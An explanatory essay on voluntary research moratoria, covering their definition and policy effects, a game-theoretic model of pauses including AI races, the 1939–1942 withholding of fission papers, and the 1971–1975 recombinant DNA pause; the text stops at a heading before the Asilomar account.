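# Voluntary Research Moratoria and the Policy Made During Them

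## What a voluntary moratorium is and how it could help policy

A voluntary research moratorium is an agreement among researchers to stop a defined kind of work for a time, though no law requires it. Researchers have usually turned to one when they feared that a new line of work could do serious harm and nobody had yet written rules for it. Biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) in 1974, influenza researchers stopped making more transmissible bird flu viruses in 2012, and AI developers paused some of their training in 2026. Somebody still has to write rules for how the work should continue after a pause, and the pause may make that easier or harder.

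Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, define a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. The word comes from Roman law, where it meant an imperial edict that let debtors pay late. Herzog and Parson compared twelve moratoria, on subjects from whaling to human cloning. Anyone designing a moratorium has to decide what it covers, who adopts it, who must obey it, and whether it ends on a set date, after an outside event or when the participants decide. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, add that the activity must otherwise be legal and that an open-ended halt is not a moratorium. Everyday usage is looser, and *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's 1997 review for a US bioethics commission, found that people sometimes used the word for a ban they didn't want to call a ban.

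### Other ways to stop research

A funding pause is a government's decision to stop paying for a kind of research, and it binds only those the government funds. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, and agency heads could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

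A legal ban applies to everyone under a country's law and has no planned end. Cook-Deegan gives the example of German law, which makes it a crime to alter the genes that a child will inherit. The terms "ban" and "moratorium" overlap in practice because legislatures also pass moratoria as binding laws. For that reason, a 2019 University of Nottingham blog post described it as puzzling that scientists who wanted a moratorium on gene-edited babies asked only for a voluntary pledge.

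A unilateral pause is a halt by one laboratory or company, whether or not others do the same. OpenAI announced something close to one in August 2026, saying it was temporarily slowing work on its leading models (Bond, *AI CEOs call for industry slowdown*, 2026).

Withholding publication is a different measure, in which researchers have already done the experiment but keep back the results. In January 2012, Popular Science's *A New Moratorium on Research Into Engineered Avian Flu* reported that influenza researchers had stopped their experiments and that two finished papers on how to modify the virus were staying unpublished for the time being. Holding back a paper makes it harder for others to copy the work, but does nothing about the viruses already in storage or about further experiments.

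Institutions can also impose a pause on their own staff. In July 2021 the heads of five French public research bodies suspended all their work on prions, the misfolded proteins that cause Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a brain disease that is always fatal. INRAE's *Suspension provisoire des travaux sur les prions dans les laboratoires de recherche*, the announcement from the national agricultural research institute, says the directors decided this jointly, with the research ministry's agreement. No law required the institutions to stop, but their scientists had to comply with the decision.

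### How a pause could lead to better rules

The most obvious benefit of a moratorium is time to assess the risks. When a risky activity is growing fast, risk assessment falls further behind each month, and one laboratory cannot change that by stopping alone. Acting early also makes a halt easier to accept. Herzog and Parson observe that a moratorium on a new activity disrupts less than one on an old practice, since fewer people depend on it for a living. The time is useful only if the pause covers the dangerous work but allows the research that would show how dangerous it is. That was fairly easy for recombinant DNA and influenza because the main worry in both was an escape from the laboratory, and researchers could study containment without doing the risky experiments.

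A pause also signals to outsiders that the people who know the work best are worried about it. Because these scientists are giving up their own experiments, their warning is more believable than one from someone with nothing to lose. However, Herzog and Parson point out that insiders who see no need for a pause may still back one to calm the public, keep control and avoid heavier restrictions from outside.

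Pauses can give policymakers a deadline and a forum. Within days of the news of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, President Clinton barred federal funding for attempts to clone humans and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission ninety days to report on the law and ethics of cloning. He also asked researchers not covered by the ban to hold off voluntarily. The biotechnology industry's trade association agreed, in a letter published as BIO's *Support of Voluntary Moratorium*, to do so while the commission worked.

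In June 2007, with no research on hold, a US advisory board approved a framework for overseeing dual-use research, meaning research done for good ends whose results could also cause serious harm. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* recounts that no policy followed for almost five years, until the bird flu papers prompted action. This is weaker evidence for pauses than it may seem, because alarm over the papers both ended the delay and produced the 2012 pause, so the policy might well have come without the pause.

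Last, a pause shifts the burden of making the case from people who want research stopped to people who want it resumed, and if nobody decides anything, the research stays stopped. The US committee that reviewed gene therapy announced that it would not "at present" consider proposals for inheritable changes. By Cook-Deegan's account, that wording had worked as a ban for ten years by 1997, and the committee could drop it without going to Congress.

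Defaults like this can persist after the reasons for them are gone. An essay in Just Security on proposals to cool the climate by reflecting sunlight warns that moratoria are hard to undo and that people later remember them as stricter than they were. Its example is a 2010 decision under the UN biodiversity convention that many people now call a moratorium, although it only invited governments to consider guidance against climate engineering and explicitly allowed some small experiments.

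### How a pause could lead to worse rules

A voluntary moratorium may lead legislators to conclude that the problem is under control. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. Others may therefore see less need for a law if researchers observe a pause well. However, the experiments concerned pollution, not research, and a halt may frighten people more than a voluntary programme does. In September 2026, the Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* made a similar charge against the proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI companies slow down together.

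Forestalling a law can be good or bad, depending on the law. Cook-Deegan discusses a proposed technique that would let a woman with a disease of the mitochondria (small cell structures with their own genes) use another woman's egg to have a healthy, genetically related child. A US committee could have agreed to consider it. In Germany the technique was very likely a crime under a statute whose drafters had a different procedure in mind, and only parliament could change that.

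A pause can also remove the urgency to make rules without prompting any work on them. US regulations once barred federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation unless a national ethics board had reviewed it. The board lost its budget to another commission and stopped work in 1980, and successive health secretaries did not replace it. The research continued in private clinics. As Cook-Deegan recounts, a congressional research office concluded in 1988 that the government had thereby given up its most direct means of influencing the field. This was a funding halt rather than a voluntary pause, but a voluntary pause could stall in the same way if nobody were responsible for ending it.

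A voluntary moratorium could also leave research to less careful laboratories. Kaan and colleagues worry that researchers would move to countries with fewer restrictions and less oversight. Even if nobody moved, the laboratories most worried about a risk would be the first to stop, and those least worried would take the lead.

### The collective-action problem

Laboratories may all want a pause and still fail to get one. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, must each decide whether to pause or continue without knowing the other's decision. The payoffs represent everything each laboratory cares about, including prestige, money and safety. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

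| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
| A continues | 9, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B pauses, A gets 6 by pausing too and 9 by continuing alone. If B continues, A gets 1 by pausing alone and 4 by continuing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore continue and get 4 each, although each would have got 6 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Fountain (2026), in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research*, describes the AI industry in the same way, with no company wanting to slow down unless all of them do.

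Now suppose that a laboratory that continues incurs a penalty, *p*. If its rival pauses, it gets 9 − *p* by continuing and 6 by pausing. If its rival continues, it gets 4 − *p* by continuing and 1 by pausing. Pausing is better in both cases when *p* is above 3, so both laboratories pause, each gets 6, and neither incurs the penalty.

Such penalties exist in science even without a statute. Funders can withdraw grants, and journals can refuse papers. Martin Cline, an American physician who treated patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA in breach of US guidelines, lost a chairmanship and several grants and found new grants much harder to win. Herzog and Parson also cite the pressure of colleagues' disapproval. These penalties work best on people who need public money and a good reputation among their peers, and less well on a company that funds its own research and does not need to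 publish it.

The example also depends on both laboratories preferring a joint pause to a joint race, and they may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which, within a single round, two reckless developers do better than two careful ones. Game theorists call this deadlock, and a joint pause would leave both developers worse off in that round. But the risk builds up over the whole race. Two careful players then expect 59 points each, and two reckless ones expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. Care is therefore better for both once the chance of ruin passes about 13%, even though recklessness still does better in each round.

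Fear of disaster can change the game in another way. If a laboratory that continues alone expects an accident, and its payoff for doing so falls from 9 to 5, each laboratory will pause as long as it trusts the other to pause. It then needs assurance more than a threat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a similar result in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two states deciding whether to build AI far beyond human ability. If both states rate the cost of losing control high enough, each pauses out of self-interest. Under other conditions, the leading state pauses and the one behind races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a joint pause are still narrow but widening.

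One objection is that a scientist who abstains achieves nothing, because somebody else will soon do the same work. This objection is weaker in smaller fields. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* cites the bird flu pause of 2012 as a reason to doubt that it always holds. In that pause, a small number of researchers agreed to stop, and a whole line of experiments stopped with them.

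### Five questions to ask of a pause

Whether a pause did anything for policy depends on the answers to five questions:

1. What work stopped?
2. For how long?
3. Who complied?
4. What rule followed, and when?
5. What would probably have happened without the pause?

The last question, the counterfactual, is the hardest to answer because good rules may follow a pause that had nothing to do with them. A pause may also have been sensible even if the danger turned out to be imaginary. *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study of the 1970s debate over recombinant DNA, therefore examines separately whether the scientists' fears were correct, whether they were reasonable at the time, and whether the plan would have worked had the fears come true.

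These questions can be applied to the French prion suspension, which covered all prion research at the five institutions. A laboratory worker who had injured herself during an experiment in 2010 had died of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease in 2019, and a retired colleague from the same institute now had the disease too. The directors announced a three-month halt from 27 July 2021. In October they extended it to the end of the year to wait for a government inspection, according to the French Ministry of Agriculture's *Prolongation du moratoire sur les travaux de recherche et d’expérimentation* (2021). The first INRAE unit got permission to restart only from 1 September 2022, more than thirteen months after the halt began. Compliance was simpler than in most pauses because the directors were suspending work in their own laboratories.

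The rules for restarting research came in January 2022. The inspectors thought the retired worker had probably caught the disease through a cut from contaminated material. The French Ministry of Agriculture's *L’IGÉSR et le CGAAER précisent les conditions de sortie du moratoire* (2022) lists their conditions: an outside audit of each laboratory against a common safety guide, a separate decision on whether each laboratory could restart, and an individual record of every worker's training, health checks and exposure to prions. The five institutions accepted the conditions.

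It is less clear how much of this the pause produced. INRAE's *Reprise partielle des travaux de recherche relatifs aux maladies à prions* (2022) acknowledges that, in an earlier inspection begun after the first death, inspectors had already asked the institutions to write the common guide, so it would probably have appeared without the pause, though perhaps later. The audits are more likely to have resulted from the pause. The earlier inspectors had found that the laboratories they visited complied with the regulations, and research had continued. After the suspension, a laboratory had to pass an outside audit before it could reopen.

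## Nuclear physicists withhold their results, 1939–1942

In 1939 and 1940, physicists in the United States tried twice to keep discoveries about uranium out of scientific journals, because German physicists read the same journals and might use the results to build a bomb. The first attempt failed within weeks, but the second held, and some papers stayed unpublished until 1946. Both attempts covered only publication, and the research continued and grew.

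Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany when Hitler took power, led the first attempt. In 1934 he patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. A year later he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists thought scientific secrecy was wrong and Szilard's chain reaction was unworkable. They were right that the mechanisms he had in mind would not work. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, argues that nobody in 1934 had good reason to believe Szilard, because his scheme needed a nuclear reaction that nobody had yet found.

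### The first attempt, 1939

That reaction was fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, which physicists announced in January 1939. By mid-March, Szilard and Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had found that each fission also releases about two new neutrons. Those neutrons could split more nuclei, which would release still more neutrons. Such a chain reaction might produce enough energy to power or destroy a city.

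On 2 February, before anyone had shown that fission releases neutrons, Szilard had written to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments", and promised to cable if the Americans agreed to restrict publication. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about his fission work but did not mention secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their own discovery of the neutrons.

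The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to delay publication. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions.

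On 31 March their colleague Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual, which would prove who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could build such a bomb or keep the results from military experts, but went along with the plan.

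Joliot-Curie refused in early April. His group had several reasons, which Weart pieced together from papers and interviews:

- They expected nuclear power long before any bomb. They were right about the only bombs anyone had then imagined, which would have needed tons of natural uranium.
- If others published first, the French might lose both the credit and the money to develop nuclear power.
- The request seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and neither Fermi nor Bohr had written in support of it.
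- An American news agency had already reported that the Washington group had seen neutrons from uranium. Szilard answered that these were a harmless side effect, which was true, but the French thought the secret was out.

Joliot-Curie explained his position in a letter to Szilard on 19 April. He accepted an agreement in principle but said it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to study the question. He wanted assurance that others would also withhold their results, which Szilard could not give. Szilard had argued to Fermi that the Americans should withhold theirs anyway, because they could then read the French results while the French could not read theirs, and Joliot-Curie would have to agree. Nobody tested this argument, because George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to decide for Columbia, concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the Americans published too.

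On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Weart holds that this paper set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches much the same conclusion. Consistent with this, two Hamburg chemists wrote to the German War Office about nuclear explosives two days after the paper appeared. However, Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, traces a second German initiative to a talk on fission at the University of Göttingen. Fission was also a German discovery, and Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found it was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had come closer. Joliot-Curie might have delayed the German programme by agreeing to wait, but he probably could not have prevented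 it.

### The second attempt, 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists did not. In February 1940 Szilard withheld a paper in which he calculated that a nuclear reactor would probably work. *The crucial letter that started the nuclear arms race* (2012) reproduces part of a letter in which Albert Einstein used the manuscript to press for government action, warning that it would be published unless somebody held it up. The government's uranium committee did nothing about secrecy, though at its April meeting an admiral suggested that the scientists could censor themselves.

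Szilard went on persuading authors one at a time. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. This was plutonium, which offered the easiest route to a bomb. Turner agreed to delay the paper. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two physicists at Berkeley who had observed the first step of the process Turner described but had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

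Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had meanwhile proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council, which advised on science policy. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, dates his proposal to April 1940. Weart dates it to around the beginning of June. Breit chaired a subcommittee on uranium. Editors sent him papers they were unsure about, and he circulated them to the subcommittee's members and told the editors whether to publish. In an interview with Weart (*Gregory Breit*, 1975), Breit recalled that he had described the subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He also left Szilard out because some colleagues were prejudiced against him.

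Weart writes that Breit's committee had complete control over American fission papers within a few weeks. The Smyth Report describes the arrangement as purely voluntary and praises the scientists for their complete cooperation. The withheld papers included two from early 1941 on the discovery of plutonium. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) reports that they appeared in April 1946, after the journal's editor had listed 18 withheld letters and articles for release.

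The war is the most obvious reason the second attempt held. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but that physicists were now "essentially on a war basis". France was falling to the German army, so Joliot-Curie's consent no longer mattered. It also helped that nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal, whose editor cooperated, and that Breit's position at the National Research Council gave him an authority Szilard had lacked. Authors also gave up less, because Breit promised to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit.

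### Did withheld work on graphite hold back Germany?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The two main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and got a very low figure. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish it, but kept it secret after Pegram asked him to. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe got a much higher figure. The German programme turned to heavy water and never obtained enough.

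Weart wrote that publishing Fermi's figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. Many people have gone further and concluded that the Americans' silence kept Germany from building a reactor. That conclusion depends on Bothe's result being a mistake that Fermi's paper would have corrected, and Reed's history does call the result an experimental error.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) disagree in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. Absorption is given in millibarns, a unit for how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron, and impurities are given as the amount of boron that would absorb the same number of neutrons.

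| Material | Absorption (millibarns) | Impurities (parts per million of boron) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | none |
| AGOT, used in the first US reactor | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Speer, tested in the US in May 1942 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGX, ordinary US commercial graphite | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Siemens, tested by Bothe | 7.7 | 6.6 |

Bothe did make mistakes. He calculated absorption from how far neutrons travelled through the graphite and how strongly carbon scatters them. His scattering figure was too low, which raised his absorption figure for the Siemens graphite from about 7.7 to 9.2 millibarns. He also wrongly ruled out boron as an impurity, so he attributed to carbon the absorption that boron had caused. But the Americans used almost the same scattering figure, and Fermi's absorption value of 3.0 millibarns probably resulted from experimental errors. When his colleagues repeated the measurement in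 1942, they got 4.9.

German graphite was too impure. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and heated it to higher temperatures. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of any kind. German physicists also learned about the boron impurity without Fermi's help. Wilhelm Hanle measured it in April 1941, and an army review in February 1942 mentioned it but described purer carbon as practically impossible to make.

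The evidence that withholding the graphite result held back Germany is therefore weak. Fermi's figure might have led German physicists to look for cleaner graphite a year earlier, but they would still have struggled to make it. The familiar story also comes largely from Werner Heisenberg, a leader of the German programme, who blamed Bothe after the war. Turner's plutonium paper may have been more useful to withhold, since it could have shown the German army why a reactor was worth building. But Germany never got a reactor working, and it could not have made plutonium for a bomb without one. MIRI's summary concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons.

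Secrecy also kept useful information from friendly scientists. Weart notes that British researchers shared the view of French colleagues who had escaped to England that carbon was an unlikely moderator. He suggests that Fermi's result could have changed the direction of their work.

### Flerov and the silent journals

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he got hold of recent foreign journals in 1942, while a lieutenant in the Red Army, and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to build one. Igor Golovin was a colleague of Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director. The bookseller Ptak quotes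 Golovin as recalling that the lack of any American response to the 1940 discovery had helped convince Soviet scientists that the Americans were developing a bomb.

There is good evidence that Flerov wrote such letters, because both Kurchatov and the official responsible for wartime science confirmed receiving them. Whether the letters caused the Soviet programme is much less certain. According to an archive summary accompanying a letter by Kurchatov, Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943 because of both pressure from Soviet scientists and intelligence reports on the British and American work. The documents described in Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998) show that Soviet spies had obtained very detailed information. Soviet scientists also did not need the silence to think of a bomb. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar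 of Defence of USSR* (1941) had already proposed military work on atomic energy, relying mainly on research published abroad.

Flerov's inference was still correct, and it shows a weakness in this kind of secrecy, since other experts may guess why a busy field has suddenly stopped publishing. Breit's committee was only partly responsible for the silence, because most American physicists had moved to war work and had little left to publish. The restrictions were not much of a secret either. During the war, TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* was appearing half as often.

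### The research continued

The physicists withheld their results but continued their research, unlike the bird flu researchers of 2012, who stopped experiments as well. Many of the physicists wanted to build the bomb before Germany did. American fission research expanded while the papers were withheld. The Smyth Report records $6,000 from the Army and Navy in February 1940, a $40,000 contract for Columbia that November, and sixteen projects totaling about $300,000 by November 1941. Szilard and Fermi worked on the first reactor, which started up in Chicago in December 1942.

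The policy that followed was the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme to build atomic bombs. Neither Szilard's campaign nor Breit's committee seems to have been the programme's main cause. Wellerstein gives more weight to a 1941 British report that a bomb was feasible, and to Vannevar Bush, the science administrator who acted on it. The government would almost certainly have imposed secrecy on a wartime weapons project even without the volunteers. Their main contribution was to start about eighteen months before the United States entered the war, early enough to keep the discovery of plutonium out of print.

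Their system also lasted in a form they had not intended. Wellerstein describes how it changed gradually between 1939 and 1943. At first individual scientists withheld their papers, then journals reviewed papers, then civilian officials managed the secrecy, and finally the army did. The people who set up each stage expected it to be temporary. Even the military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war, but much of it became permanent.

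## The pause on recombinant DNA experiments, 1971–1975

The events that led to the pause began in 1971 with a graduate student's plan to put a monkey virus into a gut bacterium. In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists went further than the nuclear physicists had and asked colleagues throughout the world to put off two types of experiment with recombinant DNA. The pause lasted seven months, until scientists meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, agreed on precautions that would let most of the work go ahead.

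### Copying genes in bacteria

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for one protein. Biologists who want to study a gene need a great many copies of it, and bacteria can make them. The method that spread in the early 1970s has four steps:

1. An enzyme cuts the DNA at every place where a particular short sequence occurs. One such enzyme, EcoRI, leaves a short loose strand at each cut end.
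2. The same enzyme cuts open a carrier, or vector. This is often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome. It can also be a phage, a virus that infects bacteria.
3. The loose strands match, so they stick together, and a second enzyme seals the joins.
4. A bacterium takes up the new ring and copies it. As the bacterium multiplies into a colony, every cell in the colony inherits the added gene. Biologists call this cloning.

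The Stanford geneticist Stanley Cohen points out in *The Manipulation of Genes* that natural barriers normally keep unrelated organisms from exchanging genes. Cloning gets around those barriers, and nobody knew what the consequences would be.

The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*. Most laboratories used a strain called K-12, which came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s. Other strains live in the human gut and can swap DNA with other bacteria, including some that cause disease.

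The virus was SV40, which causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), writes that researchers discovered it in 1960 in the monkey kidney cells that manufacturers used to grow polio vaccine. Several million people had received vaccine from contaminated batches. The available information showed no change in their cancer rates, but nobody had followed them closely enough to be sure.

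People worried that E. coli carrying SV40 genes might escape from a laboratory and carry those genes from one person's gut to another's. To cause cancer, the bacteria would have had to survive outside the laboratory or pass their plasmid to bacteria that could, and the virus genes would then have had to affect human cells. In 1971 nobody knew how likely any of these steps was.

### The experiment that Berg put off

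Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use the virus SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His colleague David Jackson was going to join the virus's DNA to a plasmid. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reconstructs the part assigned to Janet Mertz, a graduate student who joined Berg's laboratory in December 1970. She was to put the joined DNA into E. coli, let the bacteria copy it, and use the copies to find out what each SV40 gene did.

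In June 1971 Mertz took a course on animal viruses at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York and described the plan during a discussion of safety. Robert Pollack, the instructor, was appalled, and he telephoned Berg on 28 June. According to Fredrickson, Pollack suggested using a phage that could not grow in a gut bacterium. This was an early version of an idea that became important at Asilomar, where scientists proposed making experiments safer by using organisms that could not live outside the laboratory.

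Berg was indignant and at first saw no real danger. After he consulted other scientists, including NIH virologists who worked on SV40, he could not rule it out. By the winter he had decided not to put the joined DNA into E. coli. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that Berg had never meant to put the DNA into bacteria. This is hard to reconcile with Mertz's project, and both Fredrickson and Yi describe that step as part of the plan.

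Mertz had her own reasons for stopping. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), she had taken a class on the possible medical, military and eugenic uses of genetic engineering, and she had doubts about developing it at all. She also feared an accident, and Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes her as not wanting to have "created a monster that killed a million people".

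Berg's laboratory gave up only the step involving bacteria. In October 1971 Jackson joined SV40 to the plasmid in a test tube. The next year Mertz and Ronald Davis, another Stanford biochemist, discovered that EcoRI leaves matching loose ends when it cuts DNA, which made joining DNA far easier. By June 1972 Mertz had made SV40 hybrids that could, in theory, have multiplied in either bacteria or animal cells. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had put them into E. coli, she answered that she had destroyed them in a steriliser. Cohen and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used the new technique on DNA that did not come from viruses and became the first to clone recombinant DNA. Yi argues that the unilateral pause by Berg's laboratory gave them the chance to do so first.

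Berg also organised a meeting at Asilomar in January 1973, where about a hundred scientists discussed the hazards of tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any known laboratory virus caused cancer in people. Francis Black of Yale argued that a cure might be worth even five or ten deaths. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that those who died might easily be people with no part in the research. Berg then had the laboratory's staff tested, and all of them had antibodies to SV40. The result suggested that the virus had been escaping from its dishes, though many people who had received the early polio vaccine had the same antibodies.

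### The letters of 1973 and 1974

In March 1973 Cohen and Boyer joined two plasmids, each of which made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic, and E. coli copied the combined plasmid. Boyer described the work that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked for a discussion of the hazards. The chairs set aside half an hour for it on the last morning, when some participants had left. Those who remained voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government.

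The chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Soll of Yale, warned in their draft that scientists might eventually create new kinds of viruses whose behaviour nobody could predict. They asked for a committee to study the problem and recommend guidelines if they seemed necessary, but did not ask anyone to stop work. *Science* published the final version, Singer and Soll (1973), in September.

Over the following months the technique spread. By October John Morrow, another student of Berg's, had cloned frog DNA in E. coli with Cohen and Boyer, without telling Berg beforehand. It was the first time anyone had copied an animal's genes in bacteria. Scientists kept telephoning Berg for materials, and when he asked why, some described alarming experiments that they had not thought through. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that some who requested plasmids were planning the tumour virus experiment that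 Berg had given up.

The Academy made Berg chairman of its committee, on Singer's suggestion. Berg and six others met at MIT on 17 April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments, and the group decided to do so. Four more scientists, including Cohen, later signed the group's letter. Cohen had learned that nobody at the meeting specialised in plasmids, and he feared that the committee would restrict his field in particular. He threatened to publish his own letter until Berg invited him to sign. The Academy's president insisted that the group's letter come from an official committee, so that it wouldn't look like a private appeal.

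This became known as the Berg letter. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer these experiments:

- **Type 1:** making new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria resistance to an antibiotic, or the ability to make a toxin, when that strain did not already have it. Type 1 also covered plasmids with new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless the combination already existed in nature.
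- **Type 2:** joining any DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they caused tumours, to plasmids, to the DNA of other viruses or to anything else that copies itself.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" was more lenient about other animal DNA. It asked scientists to weigh carefully any plan to join such DNA to a plasmid or phage, because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses. Morrow's frog experiment and similar work on fruit flies therefore fell outside the moratorium.

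The signers asked the director of the NIH to immediately consider setting up an advisory committee to oversee experiments measuring the hazards, develop ways to keep the new molecules from spreading, and write guidelines for researchers. They also called for an international meeting early in 1975. They set no end date for the pause, which was to continue until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and had settled some of the open questions. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never be done as a result.

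### Who observed the pause

The National Library of Medicine states that everyone observed the moratorium, and *The Asilomar Conference* reaches the same conclusion. The available evidence about particular laboratories and countries is consistent with that claim but does not prove it.

In the United States, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent a sixteen-page memorandum to the signers and hundreds of copies to other biologists, pledging to stop his Type 1 experiments and not to start any of Type 2. He also wanted some of the restrictions tightened. David Baltimore of MIT, one of the signers, put aside polio work that would have used the new technique. Fredrickson reports that the French government's research agency applied the same limits when it reviewed grants that summer. French scientists who depended on those grants therefore faced limits on their funding in addition to the voluntary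 pause.

In Britain the Advisory Board for the Research Councils set up a working party to decide how to respond, and the government presented the working party's report to Parliament in January 1975. Some British scientists were annoyed. Ephraim Anderson, who studied resistance plasmids at the Public Health Laboratory Service, read a version of the statement in *Nature* from which the printers had dropped a word, making it look as though the Americans had banned his long-standing research. He wrote to the journal to complain that the statement was pompous.

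The histories report no breach of the 1974 pause. Yi describes a San Francisco laboratory that used a plasmid before the NIH had certified it, but this was later, under the NIH guidelines. But nobody was inspecting laboratories in 1974, so a scientist could have broken the pause unnoticed. Biologists had not always kept such promises. From 1972 the NIH supplied certain hybrid viruses only to researchers who signed an agreement to take precautions, and Fredrickson notes that a number of them failed to honour it.

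Still, widespread compliance is plausible, because the pause was easy to join. Few laboratories could do the work, and they relied on one another for materials. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI and Cohen's had the most useful plasmid, so a newcomer usually had to ask one of the letter's signers. The NIH paid for most research on recombinant DNA and could withhold its money, a penalty that can make pausing a laboratory's best choice. Laboratories also gave up little by pausing. Biologists could go on cloning frog and fly genes, and they knew that a meeting would reconsider the matter within months. Distillations describes research around the world as being on ice, but only the two types of experiment in the letter were paused.

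These conditions would not have lasted indefinitely. Berg said that Cohen and Boyer's method "made it possible for anybody to do anything", and as more laboratories learned it, the signers would have had less influence over who used it.

### Four days at Asilomar

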